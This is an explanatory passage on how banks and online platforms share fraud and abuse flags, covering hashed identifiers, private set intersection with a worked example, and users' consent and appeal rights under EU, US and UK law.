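A list of which accounts belong to the same person would be useful to a repressive government. OpenAI reports that one ChatGPT user, whose prompts resembled the work of China's police, asked for the design of a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". Such a list would make that system much more powerful. Article 75 restricts how partners may pass information on, but lets them give it to law enforcement or a court on request, subject to any authorisation that national law requires. How much protection that requirement gives therefore depends on the country's law.

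### Comparing lists without revealing them

Companies often reduce these risks by exchanging hashes instead of the original identifiers. A hash function turns a phone number into a long code that nobody can practically reverse by calculation. Hashing still doesn't protect phone numbers, because there are few enough that someone can hash them all. The American numbering system allows at most about 6.4 billion ordinary numbers. With common hash functions, a good graphics card can calculate a billion hashes a second, so it could hash every number in under seven seconds. Anyone with the shared list could then look up the phone number behind each code.

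A deliberately slow hash function gives only limited protection. If each hash took a tenth of a second, one processor would need about 20 years to try every number, but 1,000 processors would need only about a week. Adding a secret key stops anyone without the key, but any partner that holds it can still try every number.

Private set intersection, a better method, lets two companies find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. Suppose platforms A and B have each banned three phone numbers, and each phone number is represented by a small whole number. A secretly chooses the power 2 and squares its numbers, while B secretly chooses the power 3 and cubes its own. They exchange the results, and each then applies its own power to the numbers it received.

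| Platform | Original number | After its own power | After the other platform's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 25 | 15,625 |
| A | 7 | 49 | 117,649 |
| A | 11 | 121 | 1,771,561 |
| B | 7 | 343 | 117,649 |
| B | 12 | 1,728 | 2,985,984 |
| B | 20 | 8,000 | 64,000,000 |

The number 7 produces 117,649 on both sides because squaring and then cubing gives the same result as cubing and then squaring. If B returns A's results in their original order, A knows that its second number was the match. With numbers this small, B could recover the 7 by taking the square root of 49. Real systems hash each identifier to a very large number, then raise it to an enormous power and keep only the remainder after a division, which nobody can practically reverse.

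If A and B follow the procedure honestly, A learns nothing about 12 and 20 except that B's list has two other entries. But A could cheat by submitting millions of possible phone numbers to learn which ones B has banned. The partners therefore need to limit the size and frequency of comparisons, and ideally prove that the numbers came from real investigations.

The method also cannot correct a wrong flag. If the number 7 belongs to a woman whom both platforms banned by mistake, the calculation will still find the match, and both platforms will become more confident in the ban. It would find no match if a careful operator used different numbers on each platform.

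Neither encryption nor federated learning puts the data outside privacy law. The BIS Innovation Hub warns in its Aurora report that encrypted data may still count as pseudonymous rather than anonymous, because someone with the key or other information can trace it back to a person, and that an attacker might reconstruct some of the original data from the updates in federated learning. The Council of the EU's 2026 text on changes to Europe's data protection law covers cases where a company passes pseudonymised data to another that can identify the people in it. A shared list of hashed phone numbers would be such a case, since any recipient could hash every possible number and look for matches.

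### Consent and appeal

Banks and platforms rarely need a person's consent to share a suspicion about her. In the United States, a bank needs an applicant's signed consent to ask the Social Security Administration whether her number is genuine, but it can tell forty other banks that it suspects her of fraud without asking her. Requiring consent for every warning would defeat the purpose, because fraudsters would refuse. A person's protection therefore depends mainly on what she can find out and challenge afterwards.

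| | American bank customer | EU bank customer, from July 2027 | EU platform user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must she consent to the sharing? | No, under section 314(b) | No, under Article 75 | Usually not, if the platform has a legitimate interest in preventing abuse |
| Will she learn of it? | The bank is not liable if it doesn't tell her | She can ask for her data, but secrecy rules may prevent a full answer | She can ask for her data, and must usually get reasons if she loses her account |
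| Must the recipient check the information? | Section 314(b) does not make this a condition | Yes, before any decision that affects her | No rule specific to shared signals |

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, covers both banks and platforms. It generally gives people the right to see their data, correct mistakes and object to some uses. It also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing someone a bank loan can be such a decision. Closing a social media account may also qualify if the user relies on it for her income, but is less likely to if she uses it only to follow football.

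Bank secrecy limits these rights. American banks may not reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report, even to the customer it concerns, and European law has a similar rule. These rules keep banks from warning criminals that they are under investigation. An innocent customer may therefore know that a bank has closed her account but not why, which makes it hard to respond with the right evidence. The EDPB and the EU's anti-money-laundering authority plan to consult on draft guidelines for Article 75 in the first half of 2027, so it is not yet clear how banks will reconcile secrecy with customers' rights.

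In one respect, European platform users are better protected than bank customers. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that suspends an account must normally explain its reasons and offer a free complaint procedure, and it may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The Toronto woman who lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile would have had these protections if she had lived in the EU. If the complaint fails, the user can go to an independent dispute body, though its decision does not bind the platform.

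American platform users have fewer guarantees because the United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. Their rights depend largely on their state and on the platform's terms. In Britain, a bank customer with a Cifas marker can go to an ombudsman whose decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it, but no equivalent ombudsman can order a platform to restore an account.

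A successful appeal may not fully undo a mistaken flag that companies have shared. The platform's explanation doesn't have to name the partner that supplied the flag, so the user may recover one account without learning where the mistake began. If nobody corrects it at the source, she could later lose an account on another platform because of the same flag.
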